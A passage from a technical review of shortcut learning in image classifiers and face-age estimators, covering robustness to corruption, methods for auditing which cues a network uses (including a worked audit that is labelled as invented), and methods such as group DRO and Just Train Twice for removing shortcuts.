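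An estimator could also use cues that survive blur. *TAA-GCN* (Korban, Youngs and Acton, 2023) describes a network that combines the positions of facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, with small image patches around them. On UTKFace, the positions alone gave an MAE of 5.5 years, the patches alone 5.1, and the two together 4.2. Adding posture and clothing reduced the error to 3.5. Landmark positions contain no skin texture, so facial structure alone can evidently support a fairly good estimate.

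On another collection, PAL, the network had a mean absolute error of 3.5 years under Gaussian blur and 3.7 under motion blur. The better of two earlier methods, whose training pictures included artificially blurred faces, had an error of 6.0 years. Korban and colleagues take this as evidence that their network is reliable on blurred pictures. However, the comparison includes no sharp photographs from PAL, so it doesn't measure how much the blur reduced the network's accuracy.

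Image corruption can still affect an estimator that uses landmarks, because a program must first find the landmarks. Pacheco Reina and colleagues also tested a landmark detector on 135 difficult photographs. Its failure rate rose from 5% to 24% with the weakest noise tested, and to 22% with a Gaussian blur of σ = 2.

### Does training on stylised images help because it teaches shape?

If corruption destroys texture more easily than shape, a network that relies on shape should cope better with corrupted images. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on object recognition with the repainted photographs mentioned earlier. They redrew each ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting from a collection of 79,434, which replaced the local texture but kept most of the outlines.

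A test using networks that can see only small patches of an image checked whether texture was still enough to classify repainted photographs. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, such a network had the right answer among its top five for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of repainted ones. An unrestricted ResNet-50 scored 93% on ordinary photographs and 79% on repainted ones.

A ResNet-50 trained only on repainted pictures was more robust to noise, low contrast and most other distortions than one trained on ordinary pictures, although its training included none of these distortions. Training on both ordinary and repainted pictures improved results for 13 of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C and reduced the overall error score from 76.7 to 69.3. Accuracy on clean pictures dropped from 76.1% to 74.6%, but recovered with further training on ordinary pictures.

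Low-pass filtering was the exception, with the network trained only on repainted pictures doing worse on blurred images than the ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain unusually strong high frequencies and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges. A network can therefore rely on shape and still need high frequencies, so an age estimator that measured the exact outline of the eyelids could also fail on a blurred face.

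Repainting makes texture useless as a cue and also exposes the network to a wide variety of appearances. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet categories, adding different kinds of altered pictures to the ordinary photographs. One kind was edge drawings, which keep the outlines but contain no texture or painting style. They then counted how often each network classified 100 cue-conflict images by shape or by texture, and measured its accuracy on the 15 corruptions.

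| Pictures used besides ordinary photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge drawings and repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

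All the networks were about 87% accurate on clean pictures. Training on edge drawings quadrupled the number of shape answers and more than halved the number of texture answers, but accuracy on corrupted pictures fell. The network trained on blended pictures gave a similar number of texture answers and far fewer shape answers, yet it was the most robust. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from the variety of styles and that the stronger preference for shape is a by-product. They found the same pattern with 200 categories and with several other architectures.

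This is strong evidence that a preference for shape is not enough for robustness. It is weaker evidence that texture does no harm, because the three networks with the fewest texture answers after the repainted ones also all did better than the ordinary network. Networks trained on edge drawings may also have learned a particularly fragile kind of shape recognition, because thin, sharp lines are easily lost in a corrupted picture.

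A further experiment suggests that ordinary networks contain useful information that they barely use. Mummadi and colleagues froze nearly all the weights of a trained network and adjusted only the scale and offset of its internal signals, using pictures with one type of corruption. Accuracy rose from 43% to 77% under Gaussian blur and from 61% to 83% under speckle noise. The adjustment used the same corruption as the test, so it was a way to examine the network rather than a general remedy. If face networks are similar, an age estimator may fail on blurred pictures more because of how it weights its features than because it lacks information about facial structure.

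### Robustness to one corruption can cost robustness to another

Yin and colleagues explain part of this dispute in terms of spatial frequency. They used a stricter low-pass filter than the three-pixel average, removing all frequencies above a cutoff. Under severe filtering, a network still correctly classified more than 30% of ImageNet pictures that looked like blobs of colour. With a high-pass filter, another network correctly classified 50% of them from fine detail that people can hardly see. Low and high frequencies therefore both contain usable evidence, and training determines which a network relies on.

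A network's sensitivity to different frequencies can be measured by adding a faint wave of one frequency at a time to the test pictures. In this test, an ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on noisy pictures were much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. These networks did better on noise and many kinds of blur, but worse on fog and reduced contrast. Adversarial training, which uses small changes designed to fool the network, had a similar effect. It lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3% on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of objects.

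*Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports that training on high-frequency changes also considerably reduces accuracy on clean pictures, because the network stops using some useful fine detail. For an age estimator, that detail would include wrinkles. Training on grainy faces might stop it from overestimating age in grainy portraits, but could also make it less accurate on sharp ones.

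Frequency alone does not explain how a corruption affects accuracy. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, expecting this to improve its accuracy on foggy images. Its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Matching the frequencies was not enough because real fog has a spatial structure that random noise lacks.

Altering the training pictures in many ways works better than concentrating on one kind of alteration. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment, which applies a varied set of changes, improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports that combining low-, middle- and high-frequency changes avoids much of the trade-off. These results agree with Mummadi and colleagues' explanation that variety in the training pictures matters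 more than a preference for shape. All of these experiments used pictures of objects, not faces.

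## Detecting a shortcut in a trained network

A trained age estimator's accuracy is weak evidence of which cues it uses. Auditors can use four main kinds of test, each of which supports a different conclusion.

| Question | Methods | What the auditor needs | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which parts of the picture matter? | Saliency and occlusion maps | The network and a picture | A heat map |
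| What does the network encode? | Linear probes, concept vectors, sparse autoencoders | Access to the inner layers, and usually pictures labelled for each cue | A score for each cue, or a list of features |
| What changes the estimate? | Counterfactual edits | The network and an image editor or generator | Pairs of pictures with signed shifts |
| Does reliance on a cue cause failures? | Worst-group evaluation, shortcut testing | Labels for target and cue, and sometimes the means to retrain | Errors by group, or a correlation across many networks |

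Only the tests in the last row address whether using the cue is a mistake.

### Which parts of the picture matter

A saliency map is a heat map of how much the network's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. An occlusion map, such as the one John and colleagues made for faces, shows how the output changes when each patch of the image is covered. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and turn each into a "token", so *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* uses a variant of occlusion that leaves out one token at a time.

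These maps show where the evidence is but not what it is. Suppose one age estimator measures the fine lines beside the eyes and another measures how far the eyelids droop. Covering the eye region removes the evidence for both, so their occlusion maps mark the same place. A saliency map is more detailed, but the lines begin at the edge of the eyelid, so any smoothing of the map merges the two. *Explaining in Style* (2021) points out that a heat map can show where a change would affect the answer but not what the change should be. Heat maps are also poor at showing attributes that have no particular location, such as film grain, which covers the whole picture.

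In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested saliency maps on networks with planted shortcuts. In one task, the networks sorted hand X-rays into five bone-age categories. The researchers added a hospital tag to the pre-puberty X-rays in the training set, which let a network learn that the tag meant "pre-puberty". They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays moved more than 85% of them into that category.

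They then compared the maps for tagged pictures with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A score of 1 means two maps are identical, and unrelated pictures score close to 0. The table gives the range over four saliency methods.

| Task | Network relies on the tag | Network does not rely on the tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bone age | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
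| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

For dog breeds, the maps marked the tag about as clearly when the network did not use it as when it did, possibly because a tag has sharp edges, which stand out whatever the network has learned. Deep wrinkles have sharp edges too, so a map that highlights them is weak evidence that an age estimator relies on them. When the planted cue was a blurred background, none of the four methods revealed it reliably.

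### What the network encodes

A linear probe tests whether a layer of the network contains information about a cue. The auditor records the layer's activity for pictures labelled with the cue, then fits a weighted sum of that activity to predict the label, without changing the network.

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) used probes to test whether networks that detect diseases on chest X-rays also encode patients' ages. From a network trained to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the probe predicted age with an average error of 11.9 years. Guessing the mean age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The effusion network had therefore encoded some information about age without being trained to, though it might not use that information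 to detect fluid.

Concept activation vectors go a step further by measuring how sensitive the output is to a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the method:

1. The auditor collects pictures that show the concept, such as wrinkled skin, and random pictures for comparison. Some of the concepts in the paper needed only 30 pictures.
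2. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by the activity they produce in one layer.
3. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the wrinkled examples.
4. The program calculates how the output changes when the activity moves a tiny step in that direction.

The result of step 4 is a directional derivative:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

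Here f(x) is the layer's activity for picture x, and h is the rest of the network, which turns that activity into an output, such as an estimated age. Suppose the layer has two units, and a small increase in activity raises the estimate by 3 years per unit of activity in the first and 1 year per unit of activity in the second. If the wrinkle vector is (0.8, 0.6), then S = 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0, so a small step towards "wrinkled" raises the estimate. If the vector for a wide jaw is (−0.28, 0.96), then S = 0.12, so a small step towards "wide jaw" hardly changes the estimate.

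Kim and colleagues score a concept by the share of pictures in a class for which S is positive. They repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and reject a concept if its score is not consistently different from 0.5. The score does not measure the size of the effect, so a concept scores 1 whether it adds a day or ten years to every estimate.

The vector may also represent something other than the intended concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses, and collected pictures that each probe wrongly classified as containing its object. They then trained a second probe for each object, using these pictures as the positive examples. Although the second probes were never given a correct example of their object, they recognised it with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary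 probes and 50% for guessing. Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy can therefore come from whatever usually accompanies the object. For example, a "wrinkle" probe trained on ordinary portraits could mostly detect grey hair.

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) separates correlated concepts by adjusting their vectors until they are nearly at right angles to each other. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) instead analyses all the concepts together with the target. It divides the variation in a layer's activity among them and reports how much remains unexplained. Where several concepts could explain the same variation, it attributes that variation to the one that contributes most.

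In one test, Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer network on pictures without any microscope artefact, so it could not have learned to use one. They then audited it on pictures in which the artefact increasingly coincided with melanoma. The probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the artefact, while ICON attributed less than 1% to it in the last two layers.

They also audited a network that estimates age from brain scans, with an average error of 2.9 years. Several concepts correlated with age scored well on the probe, and employment status scored highest after age itself. ICON attributed 77% of the variation in the estimates to age and less than 1% to the other concepts, and left 22% unexplained. The error did not change significantly on test sets built to break the usual patterns for six of the concepts. A more sensitive statistical test detected small dependencies on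 the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age.

ICON's results would be harder to interpret for wrinkles, because wrinkles are supposed to be correlated with age. In the two-cue model from the discussion of predictivity, the estimate has a correlation of 0.993 with the texture reading and 0.973 with true age, so ICON's rule would attribute about 99% of the variation to texture. If the auditor's wrinkle ratings had an additional random error of more than about 3 years, age would have the higher correlation and the rule would attribute about 95% of the variation to age, even though the estimator was the same. ICON is better suited to cues that should be unrelated to age, such as grain.

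Sparse autoencoders don't require a list of concepts. They learn a large set of features and represent a layer's activity for each picture as a combination of just a few of them. The auditor interprets each feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most strongly. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) extends the technique from language models to image encoders, multimodal models and image generators.

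A feature that looks meaningful may not control the network's answer. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that blurring the image regions marked by selected features weakened an aircraft classifier's evidence more than blurring random regions. Suppressing the features inside the network had a much smaller effect and changed none of its answers, probably because the same evidence is spread over many features. Finding a "crow's feet" feature in an age estimator would be a reason to edit crow's feet in photographs and measure the change in estimated age, but it would not replace that test.

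### What changes the estimate

The counterfactual edits with beards and makeup tested cues that the researchers had chosen. Generative models can also search for the changes that matter.

*Explaining in Style* presents StylEx, a system that explains classifiers, including one that sorts faces into "perceived young" and "perceived old". It uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. An encoder converts a photograph into a code, and the generator rebuilds the photograph from that code. During training, the generator also receives the classifier's output for the photograph, and a penalty applies if the classifier gives the rebuilt picture a different output. This pushes the generator to preserve the details the classifier uses.

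The generator has many internal settings, called style coordinates, each of which alters some aspect of the picture. A search procedure called AttFind selects the important ones. For the answer "old", it works as follows:

1. Take a set of faces that the classifier calls young.
2. Turn each coordinate up and down in every picture, and record how much the classifier's score for "old" changes.
3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
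4. Set aside the faces for which this change alone has a large effect, and repeat the search with the rest.

Changing up to ten of these coordinates reversed the classifier's prediction for 93.9% of 1,000 faces. When the researchers showed people the top coordinate for perceived age and asked what was changing, everyone used the word "glasses". Training the generator with the classifier made little difference for age, since the reversal rate with an ordinary generator was 93.0%. But for a classifier of retinal disease, it raised the reversal rate from 0% to 100%, because an ordinary generator had failed to reproduce the signs of disease.

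The ranking averages over many faces, so it could omit a cue that matters only for a small group. For one person in the paper, the five most influential attributes differed from those at the top of the overall ranking.

Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, explain a network that estimates age as a number. They set a target such as 80 and alter the photograph until the network's estimate is close to it. A diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, keeps the result realistic. They tried two versions of this method on the same network:

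- Altering the pixels directly mostly changed texture, by smoothing the skin or adding wrinkles.
- Altering a compressed code for the whole picture changed the shape of the face, the colour of the skin and teeth, and accessories such as glasses and earrings.

An auditor who used only the pixel method might conclude that the network relies on texture, while one who used only the code method might conclude that it relies on shape and accessories, because each method finds the changes that are easy for it to make. Ha and Bender also gave the altered pictures to a second age network. On a scale where the full age range is 1, its estimates differed from the first network's by an average of 0.26 for the pixel method and 0.18 for the code method, so some of the pixel changes probably exploited peculiarities of the first network instead of making the person look older.

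Because the code method often added glasses, Ha and Bender tested glasses separately. They used an image editor to add glasses to several photographs, and the network's age estimates rose by 7 years on average and by 11 in one case. This is good evidence that the edit affects the network, but the editor redrew the whole area around the eyes and could have changed the wrinkles there too. A control would redraw the same area without adding glasses. If that alone raised the estimates by 2 years, only about 5 of the 7 years would be due to the glasses.

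Unintended changes can also affect the whole picture. When Ha and Bender set the target age to 10 for one person, the code method made the eyes rounder but also darkened the image, which could have caused part of the drop in estimated age. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes age edits that add or remove wrinkles, dimples and eye bags. An edited picture like these shows that some combination of changes affects the estimate, but the auditor still has to test each change separately.

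### Whether reliance on a cue causes failures

Worst-group evaluation, which exposed the errors on blond men in CelebA, can reveal a shortcut through the errors it causes. For a face-age network, the groups could be smooth-skinned and heavily lined people in each decade of life. If the network relied too heavily on texture, it should greatly overestimate the ages of lined 30-year-olds and greatly underestimate those of smooth-skinned 60-year-olds. But results for rare groups are imprecise, and a group can have large errors for other reasons, such as poor photographs.

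In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) use saliency maps and error rates to look for shortcuts. For each picture, they compare the audited network's map with those of two other networks, one trained to predict the suspected attribute and one trained for the original task on balanced data. They then group pictures with similar patterns. On CelebA and four other collections, some groups had higher error rates than others, so an auditor has fewer pictures to inspect. The method needs labels for the suspected attribute, and its maps divide the picture into coarse squares, so wrinkles and eye shape are hard to separate.

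Brown and colleagues test more directly whether a cue causes unequal performance. In their study, the patient's age is the cue and the disease is the target, whereas in age estimation, age is the target. They define a shortcut as an effect of the cue that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. This definition allows legitimate uses of age, which is a risk factor for many diseases.

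Their method, shortcut testing, has five steps:

1. Add a second output to the disease network that predicts the patient's age from the same inner layers.
2. Multiply the training corrections from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes them encode it more weakly.
3. Train 125 networks, using 25 factors and five random starting points for each.
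4. Use a probe to measure how well each network encodes age, and measure how much its rates of correct detections and false alarms vary with the patient's age.
5. Calculate the correlation between the probe's error and this unfairness. A clearly negative correlation means that networks that encode age less are fairer, which is the sign of a shortcut.

The researchers also removed some patients from the effusion data to strengthen or weaken the link between age and disease.

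| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, link removed | about 0 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.07 |

The method gave the expected results on the altered effusion data. The results also confirmed that how well a network encodes age is a poor measure of how much it uses age. Among networks whose probes predicted age with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age after training without the link, but by 47% after training with the strengthened link.

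The acne network encoded age strongly and performed unequally across ages, but Brown and colleagues found no clear evidence of a shortcut. They suggest that acne might look different in older patients or that the data included too few of them. However, the result differs only slightly from that for the original effusion data, because the correlations of −0.18 and −0.22 are close but fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold for significance.

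Shortcut testing requires the training data and enough computing power to train many networks. Its result applies to the training procedure rather than to any one network, and it does not measure how much harm the shortcut does. It would also be difficult to apply to wrinkles in an age estimator, because a network that encodes wrinkles less also loses good evidence of age. Image grain would be a more suitable cue, since removing information about it should reduce accuracy only slightly.

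### Cues that nobody has named in advance

Most of these methods work best when the auditor already suspects the right cue. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers with a planted shortcut, the median rating was 4 when people saw no explanation. People who had not been warned about possible shortcuts gave a median of 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation, so they did not clearly reject the faulty classifiers. Among people who had been warned, only those shown concept vectors clearly rejected them, with a median of 2.

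*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues. Several newer tools search for such cues directly.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) extends the idea behind sparse autoencoders to all layers of a vision transformer. Its tool maps how features in earlier layers influence those in later ones. It compares the strength of each connection with how often the two features occur together, and flags possible shortcuts without labels for any cue. To check the map, the researchers switched off the ten features it ranked as most important for each of 50 kinds of object. CLIP's average accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while switching off random features did not reduce it. For DINO, another transformer, accuracy fell only from 76% to 62%, so the map captures some networks better than others. A person still has to decide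 what each feature means and whether its influence is legitimate.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes MD-PEEL, a method that compares a network's mistakes with cases in which the network was confident, identifies cues that might explain the difference, and tests each cue by changing it. In the example of the grainy portrait, the comparison might show that grain is more common in photographs of young women whose age the network overestimates. Adding grain to other portraits would then test whether it raises the network's age estimates. The method can find only cues that have already caused mistakes in the available pictures.

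*ShortKit-ML* provides a toolkit for medical images that combines probing, fairness tests and searches for groups with high error rates. Agreement between these different tests is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a positive result from any one of them.

### A worked audit of an age estimator

Suppose an auditor wants to know how much an age estimator relies on skin texture and whether this is a problem. The following audit and its results are invented.

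Ordinary filters work poorly for the edits because they remove shape along with texture. Burgert and colleagues found that a box blur kept 19% of a picture's texture and 36% of its shape, while non-local means denoising, a gentler filter, kept 71% of the texture and 80% of the shape. The auditor therefore uses a generative image editor and checks its output.

1. The auditor collects photographs of 300 people of known age, with 100 in each of three age groups.
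2. The texture edit gives each face the lines and spots typical of someone 20 years older. The structure edit gives it the proportions of someone 20 years older. A third version combines the two edits, and a control version goes through the same editor but changes only the colour of the background.
3. The auditor measures the positions of facial landmarks and the fine contrast of the skin, and redoes any edit that changed the wrong one.
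4. The network estimates the age in all five versions of each photograph. Subtracting the estimate for the original from the others gives the signed shifts.
5. A group of people guess the ages in the original, texture and control versions, with no one seeing the same face twice.

The invented results, in years:

| Age group | Control | Texture | Structure | Both | People's guesses: texture minus control |
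| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20–29 | +1.0 | +9.0 | +3.0 | +15.0 | +6.0 |
| 40–49 | +0.5 | +12.5 | +3.5 | +15.5 | +9.0 |
| 65–74 | −1.5 | +3.5 | +4.5 | +9.5 | +5.0 |

The control shifts, which should be zero, are positive for the youngest group and negative for the oldest. This would happen if the editor made the pictures slightly harder to judge and the estimates moved towards the middle. Subtracting the control shifts gives a texture effect of 8, 12 and 5 years in the three groups, and a structure effect of 2, 3 and 6 years. Without the control, the auditor would have underestimated the texture effect in the oldest group by 1.5 years. If the difference between a person's texture and control shifts has a standard deviation of 6 years, each average of 100 people has a standard error of 0.6 years, so all three texture effects are clearly different from zero.

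Applying the two edits separately and together shows whether the network treats the cues independently. In the youngest group, older skin adds 8 years to the network's estimate when the face keeps its original structure, but 12 years (15.0 − 3.0) when the structure is also made older. The network apparently gives wrinkles less weight when the rest of the face looks young, which is sensible. In the other two groups, texture has the same effect with either structure.

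In the middle group, texture has four times the effect of structure. The best possible estimator in the two-cue model also gives texture four times the weight of structure, so this ratio alone does not indicate a mistake.

If the target is apparent age, the people's guesses are the standard. Texture shifts the network's estimates about 2 years more than it shifts people's guesses in the youngest group, about 3 years more in the middle group, and about the same amount in the oldest group. If the target is chronological age, the whole texture effect is unwarranted.

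To find out whether relying on texture causes failures, the auditor needs photographs from the setting where the network will be used. Suppose this is a phone app whose users often smooth their skin with a filter. The auditor collects filtered and unfiltered photographs of the same people and compares the network with another that was trained without fine texture. Suppose the first network has a mean absolute error of 4 years on unfiltered photographs and 9 years on filtered ones, while the second has an error of 6 years on both. If a share p of the photographs are filtered, the first network's average error is 4 + 5p years. Its use of texture therefore reduces the average error when fewer than 40% of the photographs are filtered and increases it when more are.

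## Removing a shortcut

Engineers who find that a cue makes a network fail can change the training images, the input images, the training loss, or the network's features and last layer. Researchers developed most of these methods on tasks with a few categories, such as sorting CelebA faces into blond and not blond. Only two of the experiments described here concern age.

### Balancing and editing the training pictures

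A cue stops predicting the label if every combination of cue and label is equally common. CelebA has only 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training pictures, so a program that draws all four combinations of hair colour and gender equally often shows each blond man about 29 times as often as before. In the earlier example, the network's best estimate of the probability that light hair was labelled "blond" was 61% for a woman and 9% for a man. With balanced groups, it is 83% for both.

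When Sagawa and colleagues sampled the groups equally, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 47.8% to 83.3%, and average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.9%. Engineers can instead balance the groups by discarding pictures from the larger ones, but that would leave only 5,548 CelebA pictures, about 3% of the training set.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, measured how much accuracy can fall when pictures are discarded to balance a dataset. Their UrbanCars pictures show a car pasted onto a background with a second object beside it, and the model must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car type 95% of the time. Cutting every combination of car type, background and object to the size of the smallest left 1% of the pictures, and accuracy on pictures with the original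 mix of cues fell from 97.6% to 71.1%.

Balancing the labels without information about the cue can also help, according to earlier work cited in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022). Balancing cues for an age estimator would take more effort because someone would have to rate the wrinkles on every training face. Resampling also adds no variety to a small group, such as a handful of smooth-skinned 70-year-olds.

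Engineers can fill such gaps by changing the cue in a training picture and keeping its label, so that the same label appears with and without the cue. Suppose that, in the two-cue model from the discussion of predictivity, they add grain to half of the training photographs, and the grain raises the texture reading by 10 years. The best fixed weight for texture then drops from 0.76 to 0.55. The root-mean-square error rises from 3.5 to 4.7 years on clean photographs and falls from 8.3 to 4.7 years on grainy ones.

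Editing training images to remove a shortcut works only if the correct label stays the same. *Peel, Don't Whack* tested the effect of bad edits on pictures of birds with two misleading cues, the background and a watermark. Replacing the backgrounds in training raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. When 5% of the edits also swapped in a bird of the other class but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4%. If wrinkles were added to training faces, an apparent-age model would need new human guesses as labels, but a chronological-age model could keep the old labels.

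An edit can also fail to change the cue. On three of the paper's benchmarks, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits from an image generator changed the background to the other type. Generated edits did not help on CelebA either, where worst-group accuracy was 42.8% with them and 44.8% with ordinary training. In one of three runs, the automatic checks discarded the edit to gender and kept one to beards, and in the other two they kept no edits.

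### Removing the cue before prediction

A separate program can remove a cue from each picture before the network sees it, which leaves the network itself unchanged. Gavas, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *DiffClean*, did this with makeup. Their program redraws the face with a diffusion model. During training, four penalties control the result:

- The change in the picture should match the difference between the phrases "face with makeup" and "face without makeup". The penalty is 1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT), where ΔI is the change in CLIP's numerical code for the picture and ΔT is the difference between its codes for the phrases.
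- A face-recognition network should still recognise the person.
- The new picture should look similar to the old one.
- An age network's estimate for the new picture should match the person's age.

The researchers added digital makeup to 2,556 faces from nine age groups and tested the program on them. MiVOLO then estimated the ages. The table includes two earlier makeup-removal programs for comparison.

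| Pictures given to MiVOLO | Correctly judged under 18 or adult | MAE, years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With makeup | 82.8% | 6.56 |
| Cleaned by CLIP2Protect | 83.8% | 6.54 |
| Cleaned by DiffAM | 85.5% | 6.32 |
| Cleaned by DiffClean | 88.6% | 5.71 |

The comparison lacks MiVOLO's results for the same faces before the makeup, so it is unclear how much of the original error the makeup caused. The fourth penalty could also have trained DiffClean to make people look their age whether or not they wore makeup. That probably explains little of the gain, because adding this penalty reduced the error on a validation set only from 4.70 to 4.42 years. Running bare faces through DiffClean would test this more directly.

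The makeup program EleGANt produced all the test makeup and half of the training pictures. Gavas and colleagues also tested DiffClean on two collections of photographs, 3,355 in total, of people wearing real makeup. DiffClean lowered MiVOLO's average age estimate by about 1 year in one collection and 2 years in the other, with individual changes of about 3 years in both directions. The researchers describe these changes as corrections, but the people's true ages are unknown.

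Cleaning suits makeup because bare faces are common in training sets. It suits wrinkles badly, because smoothed skin is itself a sign of youth.

### Minimising the largest group loss

Blond men make up less than 1% of the CelebA pictures, so they have little influence on the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the largest:

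minimise over θ: max(L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₘ(θ))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L_g for the average loss in group g. Switching abruptly from one group to another makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues give each group a share q_g that changes gradually. In simplified form, each step consists of two updates:

1. q_g ← q_g · exp(η·L_g), after which the program divides all the shares by their sum.
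2. θ ← θ − α · (q₁∇L₁ + q₂∇L₂ + … + qₘ∇Lₘ)

The constants η and α set the step sizes. Suppose four groups start with a share of 0.25 each, blond men have a loss of 1.2 and the others 0.2, and η is 0.5. After one update, the share for blond men is 0.35, and after a second with the same losses it is 0.48. As the loss for blond men falls, the other groups regain influence.

Equal sampling lacks this feedback because it depends only on group size. When Sagawa and colleagues tested the methods on a language task, accuracy for the worst group was 64.8% with equal sampling, 66.4% with ordinary training, and 77.7% with group DRO.

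Group DRO made no difference on CelebA under standard training settings, because the network had memorised the training pictures and every group's loss was close to zero. With the strong penalty on large weights that had not helped ordinary training, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%. Stopping training early had a similar effect. Small groups are easier to memorise, and adding C/√n to the loss of each group with n pictures to account for this raised the worst-group accuracy to 87.8%.

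Group DRO could be applied to an age estimator by grouping people by decade of age and skin condition, with squared error as the loss. But the group with the largest error may not be one that a shortcut harms. People in their seventies are hard to judge for other reasons, and group DRO might give them most of the weight in training.

### Methods that need no group labels for training

Just Train Twice (JTT) uses a network's own mistakes to find the neglected pictures. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe two stages:

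1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited time and list the training pictures it gets wrong.
2. Train a second network on all the pictures, showing those on the list λ times as often.

The first network's training must stop early, or the network will memorise the rare pictures and the list will be nearly empty. On CelebA, the list contained 94.7% of the blond men, but the paper's figures imply that about three quarters of the list was blond women. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because blond hair is the rarer label. JTT may therefore have worked partly by correcting the imbalance between blond and not blond, as well as the link between hair colour and gender.

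*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) introduces LfF, a method that trains two networks at once, one of which is deliberately biased. It is based on the observation that networks first fit pictures that agree with an easy cue. The biased network minimises (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it assigns to the right answer and q is a constant between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each picture's correction by p^q. With q = 0.7, the factor is 0.93 for a picture with p = 0.9 but 0.20 for one with p = 0.1, so the biased network concentrates on pictures it already gets right.

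The second network gives each picture the weight

W = loss of biased network / (loss of biased network + loss of second network)

Suppose the task is to tell whether people are over 40 and the biased network relies on wrinkles. It gives a smooth-skinned 60-year-old a probability of 0.05 of being over 40, while the second network gives 0.5. The losses are 3.0 and 0.69, so the weight is 0.81. For a wrinkled 60-year-old, the networks give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.8, so the weight is 0.08.

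Nam and colleagues found that a correlated cue did harm only when it was easier to learn than the target. They trained networks on pictures of coloured digits, 99% of which followed a fixed pairing of digit and colour. A network trained to identify the digit was right for 50% of balanced test pictures, while one trained to identify the colour was right for almost 100%.

One test of Learning from Failure (LfF) resembles a face collection in which image quality is correlated with age. In 95% of the training pictures, each kind of object appeared with its own type of corruption, such as a particular blur or noise. LfF raised accuracy on balanced test pictures from 45% to 60%. Networks trained without the correlation reached 80%, so more than half of the loss remained.

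*Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes* (2021) introduced another method, BPA, and tested it on CelebA and other datasets. BPA groups images by similarity and adjusts the weight of each cluster during training, using the clusters in place of the missing group labels. This can work when a cue dominates the features, as gender does in CelebA, but a faint cue such as film grain might not form its own cluster.

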